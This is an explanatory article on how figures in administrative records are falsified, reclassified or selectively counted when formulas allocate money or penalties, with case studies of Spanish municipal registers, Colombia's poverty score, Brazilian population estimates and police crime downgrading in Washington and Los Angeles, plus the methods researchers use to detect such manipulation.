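# Manipulation of Administrative Statistics That Feed Automated Decisions

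## How reported figures come to drive automatic decisions

An administrative statistic is a figure that an organisation compiles from records of its routine work rather than from a survey. Examples are a police force's count of burglaries, drawn from crime reports, the length of a hospital's waiting list, drawn from bookings for operations, and the number of residents on a town's register, drawn from the residence papers it issues. Governments use these figures to describe the country, but also to distribute money, rank people or places by need and penalise poor performance. A formula or computer program may make these decisions from the figures with little human judgement. The bodies that supply the figures usually know what depends on them, and some have altered or reshaped what they report. How often this happens is hard to establish, because the people best placed to know have reasons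 to keep quiet.

### From a record to a payment

The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary* (2023) lists, among administrative data, the register of enterprises subject to value added tax and the payments those enterprises make. The tax office needs both to collect the tax. A statistician who adds up the payments to see how business is doing is using them for a purpose they weren't designed for. Hand, in *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018), calls such records "data exhaust", left over after the organisation has used them to run itself. They are appealing because they already exist, arrive quickly, and seem to cover every case instead of a sample.

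The *reporting agency* is the body that produces the figure. The *decision rule* is the formula, threshold or program that turns reported figures into an allocation, a ranking, a payment or a penalty. *‘Ghost citizens’* (Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé, 2017) describes the rule Spain's central government uses to divide a large grant among municipalities, mostly by population. Each resident has a weight of 1 in a municipality below 5,000 inhabitants, 1.17 above 5,000, 1.3 above 20,000 and 1.4 above 50,000. The higher weight applies to all residents, not only those above the threshold. In 2005 the grant came to 96 euros per resident below 5,000 inhabitants and 113 euros just above, so a town that registered its 5,001st resident gained roughly 85,000 euros a year.

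In a hypothetical case, a police district loses a grant if it records 1,000 or more burglaries in a calendar year, and this year it has had 1,020. To keep the grant, it has to leave at least 21 of them out of the count.

### Degrees of automation

How much the 1,020 matters depends on what stands between the figure and the grant.

| Link between figure and decision | In the burglary district | Who can still question the figure |
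|---|---|---|
| A figure that informs a manager | The regional commander sees 1,020 at a meeting and asks what happened | The commander, before anything follows |
| A target with sanctions | The ministry has told districts to stay below 1,000, and officials decide what to do about one that did not | The officials, who may accept an explanation |
| A published formula | The regulations withdraw the grant at 1,000, and a clerk applies them | The clerk can query the number but cannot waive the consequence |
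| A program that executes the decision | Software reads the total from the crime database on 1 January and stops the payment | Nobody, until the district appeals |
| An AI system that recommends the decision | The system analyses the burglary records with other data and advises an official to withhold the grant | The official, if he or she looks behind the advice |

Discretion decreases from the first row to the fourth, and from the second row on the district also knows exactly which number it needs. Governments adopt formulas to keep political favour out of the allocation and publish them so that everyone can check the result, but anyone who wants to end up on the right side of a published threshold can also see what figure would put them there.

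In the last row, an *AI advisory system* formally returns the decision to an official, and the district may not know how much weight burglaries carry. But an official who sees only a recommendation may be less likely to ask about the 1,020 than the clerk who saw the figure itself. Hand points out that an algorithm returns a result for almost any data it receives, and that the result may be nonsense. He cites a diagnostic system that rated high-risk asthma patients as low-risk, although nobody was trying to deceive it, because the hospital administrative data used to train it had left such cases out.

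### Four ways to get below 1,000

*Falsification* means entering false information in a record or altering a record to make it false. For example, an officer falsifies 21 burglary files by writing in each that the victim withdrew the complaint, when no victim did.

*Reclassification* moves a real event into a category that counts less, or more, under the decision rule. For example, a police district whose grant depends only on burglary might record a case as theft even though someone forced the lock of a garden shed to take a bicycle. If the officer's account still mentions the forced lock, the account is true and only the crime code is wrong, though the code may not be wrong if the recording manual is vague about sheds. If the officer leaves out the lock to make the code fit, the district has also falsified the account.

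In *selective counting*, the district changes what the figure includes or when an event counts, so the total is misleading even though each existing record is true. It might hold back the last 21 reports of December and enter them on 2 January, or leave out break-ins at student halls, arguing that the university has its own security staff.

*Changed practice* alters real behaviour to improve the figure without serving the purpose behind it. In the autumn, with the total climbing, the district stops taking burglary reports by telephone, and enough victims give up. Burglars have still broken into 1,020 homes, the police have heard about fewer than 1,000 of them, and every file is accurate. (Patrols that prevented burglaries would lower the count too, but they are what the grant is for. Patrols that push burglars over the boundary into the next district are harder to place.)

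Only falsification necessarily leaves a false record. An auditor who reads the files has some chance of catching it, and of catching reclassification where the narrative and the code disagree. The auditor would need something like the telephone log to find the held-back reports, and the crime files contain nothing about victims who never got through. A computer check that the data arrived unaltered would pass all four versions of the total. Such a check does not establish *input integrity*, the degree to which the data entering a decision system describe the world truthfully, which is much harder to secure.

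### Why the record-keeper usually has a stake

The district can do these things because the ministry relies on the district's own files, as is normal with administrative data. Under an OECD definition that Hand reproduces, the administrative agency controls how the data are collected and processed. The people who deliver the service also write the record, so a rule that judges the service by the record gives them a stake in what they write. Even a single sergeant can have such a stake, if promotion depends on the total. For this reason the UK Statistics Authority, in its regulatory standard *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data* (2015), expects government statisticians to understand how the motives of the people who enter data affect what they enter.

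When the body that reports a figure is not the one that benefits from it, the data are either more expensive to collect or less current. Until 1998 Spain based its municipal grant on a census that the national statistical office took every ten years. It then switched to population registers kept by the municipalities, which were more current but which the municipalities had a strong incentive to inflate. Foremny and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and manipulability. Keeping the records centrally does not always prevent manipulation. In Brazil, according to a study by Litschig that Foremny and colleagues discuss, the central government held the population figures and inflated them for municipalities run by its political allies.

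### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Writers on this subject tend to cite Campbell's law and Goodhart's law interchangeably, although the two have different origins and make different claims.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on evaluating government programmes, formulated his law in the 1970s. In the wording that Hand quotes, as a social indicator is used more for decisions, it becomes "more subject" to "corruption pressures" and more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The law covers both manipulation of the figure, through falsification, reclassification and selective counting, and changes to the work itself. Campbell's illustrations included Soviet nail factories, which made their largest nails when their targets were set by weight and their smallest when they were set by number.

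Campbell described a tendency, without claiming that every indicator in use is corrupt or giving a rate at which corruption grows with use. He proposed the law initially for the United States, though he thought the Soviet experience suggested it was more universal, and he called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. His best example compared election returns with census counts in Chicago. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while until recently hardly anything had depended on the census. He considered the census and the cost-of-living index relatively immune to distortion and wanted researchers to find out why.

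Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had worked on a 1970 study which found that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money, which the Bank had chosen to watch, though it continued to hold for a narrower measure. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the banks' new freedom to compete. They offered such high interest on large deposits that some customers could, arguably, profit by borrowing money and depositing it back.

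In 1975 Goodhart wrote, in what he calls a "jocular footnote", that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry in which he looks back on the phrase, says more mildly that the regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He also concedes there that he had based the idea on only limited empirical observation.

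Goodhart's law can apply even when a figure is accurate, because it concerns the relation between the figure and what it used to indicate. In Goodhart's case the deposits were real, but their connection with incomes and inflation broke down. The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and it goes well beyond what Goodhart had observed about money. Goodhart's entry also makes a point relevant to audits. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may hold back when they notice the bodies they regulate manipulating the outcome.

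### How researchers detect manipulation

Neither law helps anyone decide whether a particular set of figures is sound, so researchers look for traces of manipulation. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys research on uncovering hidden behaviour, from teachers who cheat on exams to road builders who skimp on materials.

One place to look for manipulation is around a threshold. Without the grant rule, about as many police districts nationwide should record 985 to 999 burglaries as 1,000 to 1,014, since nothing about crime changes at a round number. An excess of districts just below 1,000, typically with a shortage just above, is called *bunching*. A single district with 997 burglaries is not evidence of manipulation. In Spain, Foremny and colleagues found that about a tenth of the municipalities that should have had just under 5,000 inhabitants were missing from that range, and that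 there were too many just above it.

Bunching alone does not prove that figures were falsified. Districts near the line may really have prevented their last few burglaries, another law may use the same number, or clerks may round. The Spanish study therefore checked whether house-building picked up as towns approached a threshold, and found that it did not. It also considered whether other rules that change at the same population sizes could explain the pattern, which looked unlikely. Research on a similar grant in Belgium, discussed in the Spanish study, found no over-reporting but faster growth in population and housing near the thresholds, so municipalities there seem to have tried to attract actual residents.

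Researchers can also compare the reported figure with an *independent benchmark*, a second measure of the same thing by someone with no stake in the result. For burglary this might be a household survey or insurers' claims. The UK Statistics Authority's *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* (2015) includes such comparisons at its most demanding level of checking. When the figures differ, the innocent explanation is usually that the two sources measure different things. Police records and the crime survey in England and Wales have at times moved in opposite directions, which Hand attributes to their different definitions of crimes and victims. He also cites research by the insurer Direct Line suggesting that many people do not report crimes for fear that a bad crime map would lower the price of their house. A steady gap between the police count and the survey is therefore weak evidence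 against the police, but a gap that appears only in districts close to 1,000 is much stronger evidence. The Spanish result is of this second kind, because the bunching disappeared when the researchers looked at census figures instead of the registers.

Improbable patterns in the records are a third kind of trace. In many large collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the leading digits follow Benford's distribution, in which a digit *d* comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and under 5 per cent with 9. Invented numbers often depart from this distribution, but honest ones may too. For example, burglary totals that all lie between 900 and 1,100 can only begin with a 9 or a 1. In the hypothetical district, a more telling sign would be 21 complaints withdrawn in the last week of December, all in the same words and under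 the same login, though a clerk clearing the year's backlog with a template could produce the same pattern. Hand reports as a lesson of data mining that most unusual structures in large data sets come from errors in the data, such as weights of 1 lb entered as 11 lb, wrongly set clocks and instruments that failed unnoticed.

Finally, researchers can compare the figures from before and after a rule change. If thefts from sheds jump in the month the grant rule takes effect, and burglaries drop by the same number, reclassification is a likely explanation. In Spain, over-reporting was higher from 1998 to 2005 and almost vanished afterwards, when the statistical office improved its enforcement. But other things can change at the same time. Campbell warned that new administrations tend to alter the record-keeping along with the programme, and that a programme introduced after an unusually bad year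 is often followed by an improvement that would have happened anyway. Researchers have to rule out new definitions, new software and a return to normal, ideally by comparing districts that came under the rule with others that did not.

None of this establishes intent. An officer who codes a shed break-in as theft because the manual is unclear produces the same record as one who does it for the grant. Errors that all lean in one direction can also come from carelessness, since a town hall that forgets to remove people who have moved abroad will always overstate its population. In Spain, the incorrect treatment of foreign residents was the main channel of over-reporting. Negligence alone is an unconvincing explanation there because the excess clustered where the grant jumped and shrank when somebody started checking. That finding applies to municipalities as a group, and a case against any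 one of them requires other evidence. In Santa Cruz de Tenerife, an audit released in 2009 provided some. The auditors classed nearly 15,000 registered residents, around 7 per cent of the city, as "ghost citizens" and found evidence of fraudulent use of identity documents.

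## Colombia's poverty score and the release of its formula

In Colombia, municipal officials collected data on poor families for more than three years before the central government explained to them how it scored the answers. Comparing the records from before and after that explanation is the closest thing there is to a direct test of whether reporting agencies change their figures once they know the decision rule. The research on "ghost citizens" in Spain cannot show what towns would have reported without that knowledge, because they already knew the thresholds of their grant when the government began to rely on their registers.

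### How the score worked

In the early 1990s the Colombian government wanted to direct more of its social spending to the poor, so it set up the Census of the Poor, known by its Spanish acronym Sisbén, to identify them. Sisbén was a proxy means test, which estimates a family's long-term living standard from information such as housing and schooling because income alone is an unreliable guide. Municipal staff took a questionnaire door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and people in richer ones could ask for an interview. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised public health insurance. This was the main benefit that depended on the score until 2002, after which the government also used the score for housing improvements, food for the elderly and educational subsidies.

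As a safeguard, the central government wrote both the questionnaire and the computer program. But each municipality decided when to interview and processed the answers itself. Once a score was on file, no official had to judge whether the family was poor.

The score was a sum of weights, which Camacho and Conover reproduce in full in the web appendix to *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. Anyone with the list of weights can quickly work out which changes to a family's record would make it eligible. A hypothetical family of five lives in three rooms, with two children and two people in work. The house has brick walls, a zinc roof without a ceiling, a cement floor, piped water, a sewer connection and refuse collection, and the family owns two basic appliances. The main earner finished primary school and is self-employed without social security, the older members average between four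 and five years of schooling, and income per head is 40 per cent of the minimum wage. The family's score is 48.15, just too high for the insurance. If someone records the income as 30 per cent of the minimum wage, the score falls to 46.80 and the family qualifies. Recording instead that the main earner left primary school early would also be enough.

### Before and after the release

In the full working version of the study, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the urban records from 1994 to 2003, which cover about 18 million people (roughly 40 per cent of the population) in 785 municipalities.

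In the first years the scores look unremarkable, but municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around mayoral elections, most visibly before the one in 1997. Many people believed at the time that an interview was all they needed to get benefits, so a mayor could please voters by sending interviewers. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but do not call it corrupt. The interviews were real, and families could have answered truthfully whenever they were interviewed.

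Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. From 1998 there is a sharp break in the scores at 47, with many families at or just below the line and far fewer just above it. From 1994 to 1997 the estimated break was never larger than 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, 1.68 in 2001 and 1.55 in 2003. After 1998 the bursts of interviews before elections are no longer obvious in the data.

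Health insurance had already depended on the score before 1998, so a stake in the figure had not been enough to produce the break. Officials had lacked an easy way to reach 47. They may have known something about the formula, since the municipalities ran the program and a patient clerk could presumably have learned by trial which answers lowered a score. The pamphlet made such trials unnecessary, and Camacho and Conover accordingly describe the release as making cheating much easier.

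The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. Every municipality could learn the formula at about the same time, so no group remained without it to show what would have happened otherwise. Families were also learning during this period that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which made a lowered score more valuable to them and to a mayor who wanted their votes. Such knowledge spreads gradually, though, so it fits the growth of the break up to 2001 better than its sudden appearance in 1998.

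A smooth distribution before 1998 does not prove that the early scores were free of manipulation. In 1997 the scores were already somewhat lower than those calculated from a household survey of the same year, though there was no break at 47. Interviewers may have started with the poorest streets, which would explain the difference. But the same pattern would appear if someone altered answers to lower the scores without knowing how far to lower them, and a search for bunching would miss it.

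### Where the false data came in

Camacho and Conover checked whether anyone had replaced correct scores with lower ones without changing the interview answers, by running the recorded answers through the formula again. The results matched the recorded scores in more than 99 per cent of households for housing and for utilities, 97.5 per cent for education and about 89 per cent for the demographic questions. Most of the demographic mismatches concerned income, which the program expressed as a fraction of the minimum wage. Clerks had to enter that wage by hand, and in many municipalities they seem to have entered the wrong one, by accident or deliberately.

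The recomputed scores show the same break at 47 as the recorded ones. The program had therefore calculated correctly from false answers. An inspector who checked only that the software was genuine and its arithmetic correct would have passed nearly all of these files.

Manipulation was more obvious in a few municipalities. Four in one department recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the threshold. A separate group of records, concentrated in eight municipalities and mostly from after 1998, gave 14,354 families a score of zero, which would require the worst possible answer to every question.

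The recalculation does not show who supplied the false answers. Families had reason to lie, and some were said to have hidden belongings or borrowed children for the interview. An interviewer could also have written down answers the family had not given, or a superior could have ordered a clerk to change them afterwards. To narrow this down, Camacho and Conover looked for families whose scores on all four parts of the questionnaire matched those of another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. They then singled out the municipalities and months in which such matches were most common, which left about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a 1993 national household survey. Ninety-one per cent had been interviewed after 1997.

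Some of those matches may be honest, since poor families on the same street often live in similar houses and have had similar schooling. That would also put many of them below 47. It doesn't explain why so many date from after 1997, and it certainly doesn't explain the most extreme case. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet they all had the same schooling, the same earnings, the same possessions and a score of 31, and the files named the same supervisor, coordinator and data clerk. Forty-five thousand people could hardly have coordinated such a lie, and somebody in the office must have noticed. This is falsification organised from the town hall. (A score of 31 is also so far from 47 that these people add nothing to the break, so a test that looked only at the threshold would have overlooked them.)

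### Other explanations for the break

Camacho and Conover tested whether the formula itself produces more scores just below 47 than just above. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47 or at any other score.

Colombia also had a recession in 1999, when output fell by 4.2 per cent, and more families may really have become poor. But hardship would move people down the whole scale, and it is hard to see why they would stop at 47. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 provide an independent benchmark. Poverty scores calculated from their data show no break at 47 in any of the three years. The 1993 survey is the best match in wording, because the government had used it as a pilot for the Census of the Poor, and its respondents had nothing to gain from a low score. The later surveys used somewhat different questions, and there was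 no survey in 1999. Even so, the two sources differed greatly by 2003, with the official scores bunched at the threshold and the survey scores smooth.

A third possibility is that municipalities became better at finding the poor, or that poorer municipalities did their interviewing later. Within municipalities, the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant apart from the election peaks. The municipalities that interviewed later were no poorer on average. In one large municipality with a pronounced break after 1998, data from the 1993 population census show that the city blocks visited later had not been worse off than those visited earlier. Better targeting, too, would have lowered the scores without cutting them off at one number.

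These checks make it very hard to explain the break without manipulation. The total amount of cheating is less certain. In what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores altered between 1994 and 2003, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the survey data. They put the cost at around 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. These estimates depend on how well the surveys represent the people whom the municipalities chose to interview, which matters much less for the existence of a break at 47.

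### Close elections and local scrutiny

If mayors lowered scores to win votes, they should have done it most where elections were close. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later. In the version published in 2011, Camacho and Conover report that the break is larger where mayoral elections are more competitive. In the 2010 version, an increase of one standard deviation in competitiveness, measured by the winner's margin in the previous election, is associated with an increase of a little under a fifth of a standard deviation in the size of the break. The link appears in the six months before an election, but not in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. This is the pattern one would expect from vote-buying, although the main estimate rests on only 132 observations.

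Scrutiny seems to have reduced manipulation only slightly. In Camacho and Conover's final estimates, the break was about 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations smaller in municipalities with one standard deviation more community organisations, or one standard deviation more readers of the main national newspaper. The newspaper figures date from 2004, after the interviews had ended, and the study could only partly account for other differences between places with many civic groups and places with few.

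The second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, had a new questionnaire and a formula that the government kept secret.

### Population counts in Spain and Brazil

After Spain's town halls took over the population count in 1998, the national statistical office still sent them data on births, deaths and moves every month and could correct a count downwards. It could not fine a town that cheated and had to go to court for that.

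Foremny and colleagues counted each municipality once a year from 1998 to 2011 and found 362 more cases just above 5,000 residents than a smooth distribution would imply. In response to the threshold, municipalities with between 3,850 and 5,000 residents added an average of 62 people to their registers, counting the nine in ten that added none. Those that inflated their registers most seem to have invented more than 1,000 people each. Municipalities did not bunch at 10,000 residents, where a town gets a larger council but not a higher grant rate. If the average response held for every municipality, about 40 million of the 2,850 million euros distributed in 2001 went to the wrong places.

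This effect is much milder than the Colombian one, and opportunity explains more of it than politics does. The gap between register and census was wider in towns with many immigrants, whose departures the statistical office found hard to detect, and somewhat narrower where more people voted in national elections. The size of the gap did not vary measurably with how safe the mayor's majority was.

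In Brazil, by contrast, mayors could not enter the population estimates that helped determine their federal funding. The federal government shares tax revenue among municipalities through a fund that supplied about half the income of small and medium-sized ones in the 1990s. A municipality's share within its state depends on a coefficient that rises with population across 18 brackets. The coefficient is 0.6 for municipalities with up to 10,188 inhabitants and rises to 0.8 at 10,189. Between censuses, the national statistical agency estimates each municipality's population. Mayors could complain about an estimate, but the agency is supposed to derive it from earlier censuses and state-level projections.

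Litschig (2012), in *Are Rules-based Government Programs Shielded from Special-Interest Politics?*, found that the official estimates for 1989 were distributed smoothly across the thresholds. The 1991 estimates have gaps just below the thresholds and spikes just above, and 1,870 municipalities, 42 per cent of those in the fund, had one of a handful of exact values. The 1991 census shows no such pattern. Municipalities above a threshold received about 3.6 million US dollars more on average over the 1990s, because Congress froze the coefficients after the census showed how many were too high. For a small municipality, this was around 15 per cent of its annual budget. Each state's total was fixed, so the extra money came from other municipalities in the same state.

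The evidence counts against two innocent explanations. If agency officials had only rounded up doubtful cases to avoid complaints, enough municipalities would be missing from the gaps to account for the spikes, and too few are. If mayors had shown officials better local data, the estimates should have become more accurate, but Litschig compared both sets of estimates with the census and found that the share of municipalities in too high a bracket had risen from 19 to 46 per cent.

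Litschig's own results are more complicated than the favouritism towards allies that Foremny and colleagues describe. Under the right-wing government of the time, municipalities where the right and its opponents were about equally strong had a 48 per cent chance of being placed in too high a bracket, compared with 32 per cent in opposition strongholds and about 40 per cent in the government's own. The pattern came mostly from municipalities whose mayors did not belong to the right, which suggests an attempt to win over undecided voters there. After accounting for population, Litschig found no such pattern in the 1985 estimates, the last under military rule. He could not establish who ordered the changes in 1991, and he does not rule out that some municipalities paid for them.

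## Police crime records in Washington, Los Angeles and England

Several official bodies investigated police commanders in Washington, D.C., in 2025 and 2026 over downgraded crime reports. Unlike town halls in Colombia and Spain, the commanders had no exact number to aim for, only a chief who wanted the totals to fall. Their case shows how much pressure there can be to change a figure even when no formula sets a target. In Los Angeles, police misclassified assaults during the same years that they had patrol-planning software. England has audited its police forces' crime records repeatedly since 2014.

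### From a phone call to the published count

*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) describes how the city's police department handles a crime report. A resident calls 911 or 311, and an operator at a separate city agency assigns the call to a broad category. An officer goes to the scene and writes a report in Mark43, the police records system, giving an account of what happened and an offence under the D.C. criminal code. A sergeant or lieutenant reads the report and approves it or sends it back. Watch commanders or specialist branches also review certain serious offences. Approved reports feed the department's public website and its daily crime reports.

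The public figures cover only nine kinds of offence and count each incident once, under its most serious offence. A commander can therefore benefit when an incident is downgraded to an offence outside the nine, because it drops out of the figures. For example, assault with a dangerous weapon is one of the nine, but "endangerment with a firearm", the reckless firing of a gun that hits nobody, is not.

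A crime can drop out of the count before anyone writes a report. In August 2025 a supervisor who thought three calls were about the same event told a dispatcher to log them under one complaint number. The calls were about three separate burglaries close to each other. The dispatcher asked questions and the department corrected the record. Staff told the inspector general that such cases are uncommon, and nothing suggests that the supervisor meant to hide anything, but a deliberate merger would have looked the same in the records.

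The next opportunity comes when the officer chooses the offence, often after discussing it with superiors by phone. Another comes when the supervisor reviews the report and can return it for a different classification. Even after approval, authorised users of Mark43 could change the offence without a second approval, and the program did not alert the officer who wrote the report or the officer's supervisor. The department used this function legitimately to correct details for the FBI. Mark43 logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs. The website organises crimes by report date, so a report filed in January about a December crime counts towards the new year.

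Police also downgrade crimes for legitimate reasons, so a changed classification alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Witnesses sometimes withdraw their accounts, and camera footage may show that a reported robbery was an argument over a debt.

### The inquiries in Washington

News broke in July 2025 that Washington's police department had suspended a district commander accused of changing crime statistics. President Trump cited the allegation in August, when he took temporary control of the department and deployed the National Guard. Both parties in Congress then had a reason to want a particular answer about whether the statistics had been changed.

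Republican majority staff on the House Oversight Committee interviewed the seven serving district commanders and the suspended one. *Leadership Breakdown* (House Oversight Committee Majority Staff, 2025) reported that before anyone classified a crime that would enter the public figures, commanders had to tell their superiors, who had to tell Chief Pamela Smith.

One commander reported an assault with a dangerous weapon after a shooting in which nobody was hit. An executive assistant chief replied that it was endangerment with a firearm, and the shooting was classified that way. Another commander, new to a district, found that cases of people coming home to an open door and a missing television had been filed as unlawful entry and theft. The public figures might still include the theft but would not include the burglary.

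Commanders also described public humiliation at crime briefings when their numbers rose, and said they feared being transferred. The majority staff concluded that Smith had pressured commanders to lower crime classifications and that some were instructed to do so. The testimony comes from eight people whose names the committee withheld, and the examples are single incidents.

Five days later the House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff (2025) replied with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*, which draws on the same interviews. One commander said of pressure to downgrade offences, "I haven't experienced that", and another denied any indirect pressure to use the lesser offences. Several said the daily figures gave an accurate picture, and the Democrats reported that all eight agreed crime had fallen since 2023. The commander who had noticed the odd burglary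 reports said that hiding crime would lead the chief to move officers to another district, which was a reason to be honest.

The Democratic staff went too far in writing that the commanders consistently denied feeling pressure, since the commander with the shooting case had told the committee that there was always pressure towards the unreported offences. The two sets of quotations contradict each other less than the titles do. Crime can fall while commanders understate it, and a commander can want both accurate data for planning patrols and a low total for the briefing.

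U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro's office reviewed almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*, she announced that a significant number of reports had been misclassified, making crime look lower than it was, but that the conduct did not amount to a crime. FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear' under Chief Smith* describes a draft dated 10 December 2025. Witnesses told the prosecutors that downgrading had gone on for years before Smith became chief, but the prosecutors thought the pressure had grown under her and named fear of her as the main cause.

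According to counts that the Democratic staff took from a leaked copy of the draft, the prosecutors had found six wrongly classified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten aggravated assaults that should have been. If those counts are right, the shooting that the majority staff described was not a typical misclassification, and most of the errors involved other offences.

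Thefts were probably among them. In the spring of 2026, the police department's internal affairs investigators produced a 554-page report, which the department has not released. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the investigators linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data and found that one captain had downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", which is not among the nine published offences. The captain admitted that the labels were improper and blamed extreme pressure from senior officers at the briefings. The suspended commander had reclassified 157 offences and said he had done so for accuracy. Neither count can be compared with a total, so they do not give an error rate for the city.

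In May the interim chief said 13 officials had received termination letters, according to Axios' *D.C. police in turmoil after allegations of crime stats being cooked* (2026). By July, 11 of them were still on leave and the other two had left the department, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* notes that the investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. She did not speak to them and has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics.

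### What the inspector general examined

The D.C. inspector general's report of 28 July 2026 is the least partisan of these documents and the easiest to misread. Other bodies were already examining individual cases, so the inspectors asked whether the department had working safeguards. They interviewed 30 people, rode along with patrols and studied records from 2015 to 2025. They described a prolonged breakdown of controls, but they did not test whether particular reports were accurate and did not find that anyone had intended to falsify the figures. Some interviewees did say that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends those supervisors wanted.

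The percentages in the report come from a sample of 107 reports that supervisors had rejected. In 66 of them (62 per cent), the reason was a blank or thin narrative or other missing information, which Mark43 had let through without a warning. In 13 (12 per cent), the supervisor left no note explaining the rejection. These percentages don't measure how often crimes were misclassified, because a successful downgrade would be among the reports that supervisors approved.

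The most consequential finding was that the department had disbanded its Staff Review Unit when it changed records systems and had not replaced it. Until about 2013 the unit's civilians and limited-duty officers checked whether the offence on each report matched the narrative. They could send reports back, and the unit's coordinator made the final decision in disputes. They worked outside the patrol chain of command, so a district's crime total did not reflect on them. After the unit was disbanded, the checking was left to the district commanders, who also had to answer for the totals, and their supervisors. Rules from 2003 and 2012 still assigned duties to the unit.

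The D.C. Office of the Inspector General made five recommendations: a permanent and independent review of reports, documented limits on who can change records, up-to-date rules, recurring audits of recording accuracy, and a yearly check that the rules are still current. The department accepted all five and expects a new data-integrity office to be fully running by the start of 2027. But it refused one element, a comparison of emergency calls with crime reports, saying that operators don't classify calls under the criminal code and that officers at the scene often reach a different view. The inspector general asked it to reconsider because the comparison can also reveal crimes that never led to a report.

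### Motives, and what happened to the figures afterwards

Commanders used the crime figures to decide where to send patrols, and senior officers used them to judge commanders. City leaders and community groups used them to evaluate programmes and allocate money, and residents, researchers and journalists followed them online. No inquiry has shown that automatic allocation by a formula or program based on the figures motivated the downgrading. Witnesses instead described fear of humiliation and of losing a post. In practice, the figure was a target, and the penalties for missing it depended on the chief's temper. A lawsuit filed by a former sergeant in 2020 and settled in August 2025 alleged that rivalry was a motive, with police districts competing for the largest reduction in crime (The Washington Times, 2025).

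It is still unclear how far the downgrading distorted the trend. Homicides are hard to hide, and they have fallen every year since 2023. According to WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe*, the police union cites data in the FBI's system showing that violent crime rose by nearly 2 per cent in 2024, whereas the city reported a fall. But the inspector general pointed out that the FBI's system counts victims while the city counts incidents, and that it treats an assault with pepper spray as aggravated when D.C. law may not.

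By mid-May 2026 killings were down 36 per cent on a year earlier and robberies 26 per cent, while assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37 per cent. For the first half of the year the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, reported a rise of 45 per cent in aggravated assault but only 13 per cent in gun assault. Officers have a good deal of discretion in classifying assaults, and in February the department had introduced compulsory training in classification. More complete recording would explain why assaults rose as killings fell, and would also mean that the earlier assault figures were too low. Assaults may also have really increased, and nobody has yet established how much each contributed to the rise.

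### Misclassified assaults and patrol software in Los Angeles

The *Los Angeles Times* reported in August 2014 that the city's police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013. Counting them correctly would have raised the number of serious assaults by almost 14 per cent. In December 2015 the police department's inspector general estimated that the department had misclassified more than 25,000 aggravated assaults from 2008 to 2014, and that the true total was about 36 per cent above the official one.

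In 2011 the same department had begun to test PredPol, a program that forecast where crime would occur. It divided the city into boxes 500 feet on each side and marked a few of them on a map for each shift, and officers were supposed to spend spare time there. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the method. The expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* is

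λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where μₙ is the long-run rate in the box, and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times *t*ᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω at first, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. A crime that is missing from the records, or coded as an offence the program leaves out, adds nothing.

Suppose two areas, North and South, have the same amount of crime. In each, residents phone in 50 crimes a month. The police have ten patrol cars to divide between them, and each car comes across five more crimes a month. With five cars each, both areas record 75 crimes. Then the station in North starts to downgrade one report in five, so its recorded crime drops to 60. A program that divides the cars in proportion to recorded crime now gives North 4.4 cars and South 5.6. With fewer cars, the patrols in North come across fewer crimes,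 and the station still downgrades a fifth of all reports, so the next month North records 58 crimes and South 78. After a few more rounds, the split settles at about 4.2 cars to 5.8, with 57 recorded crimes in North and 79 in South.

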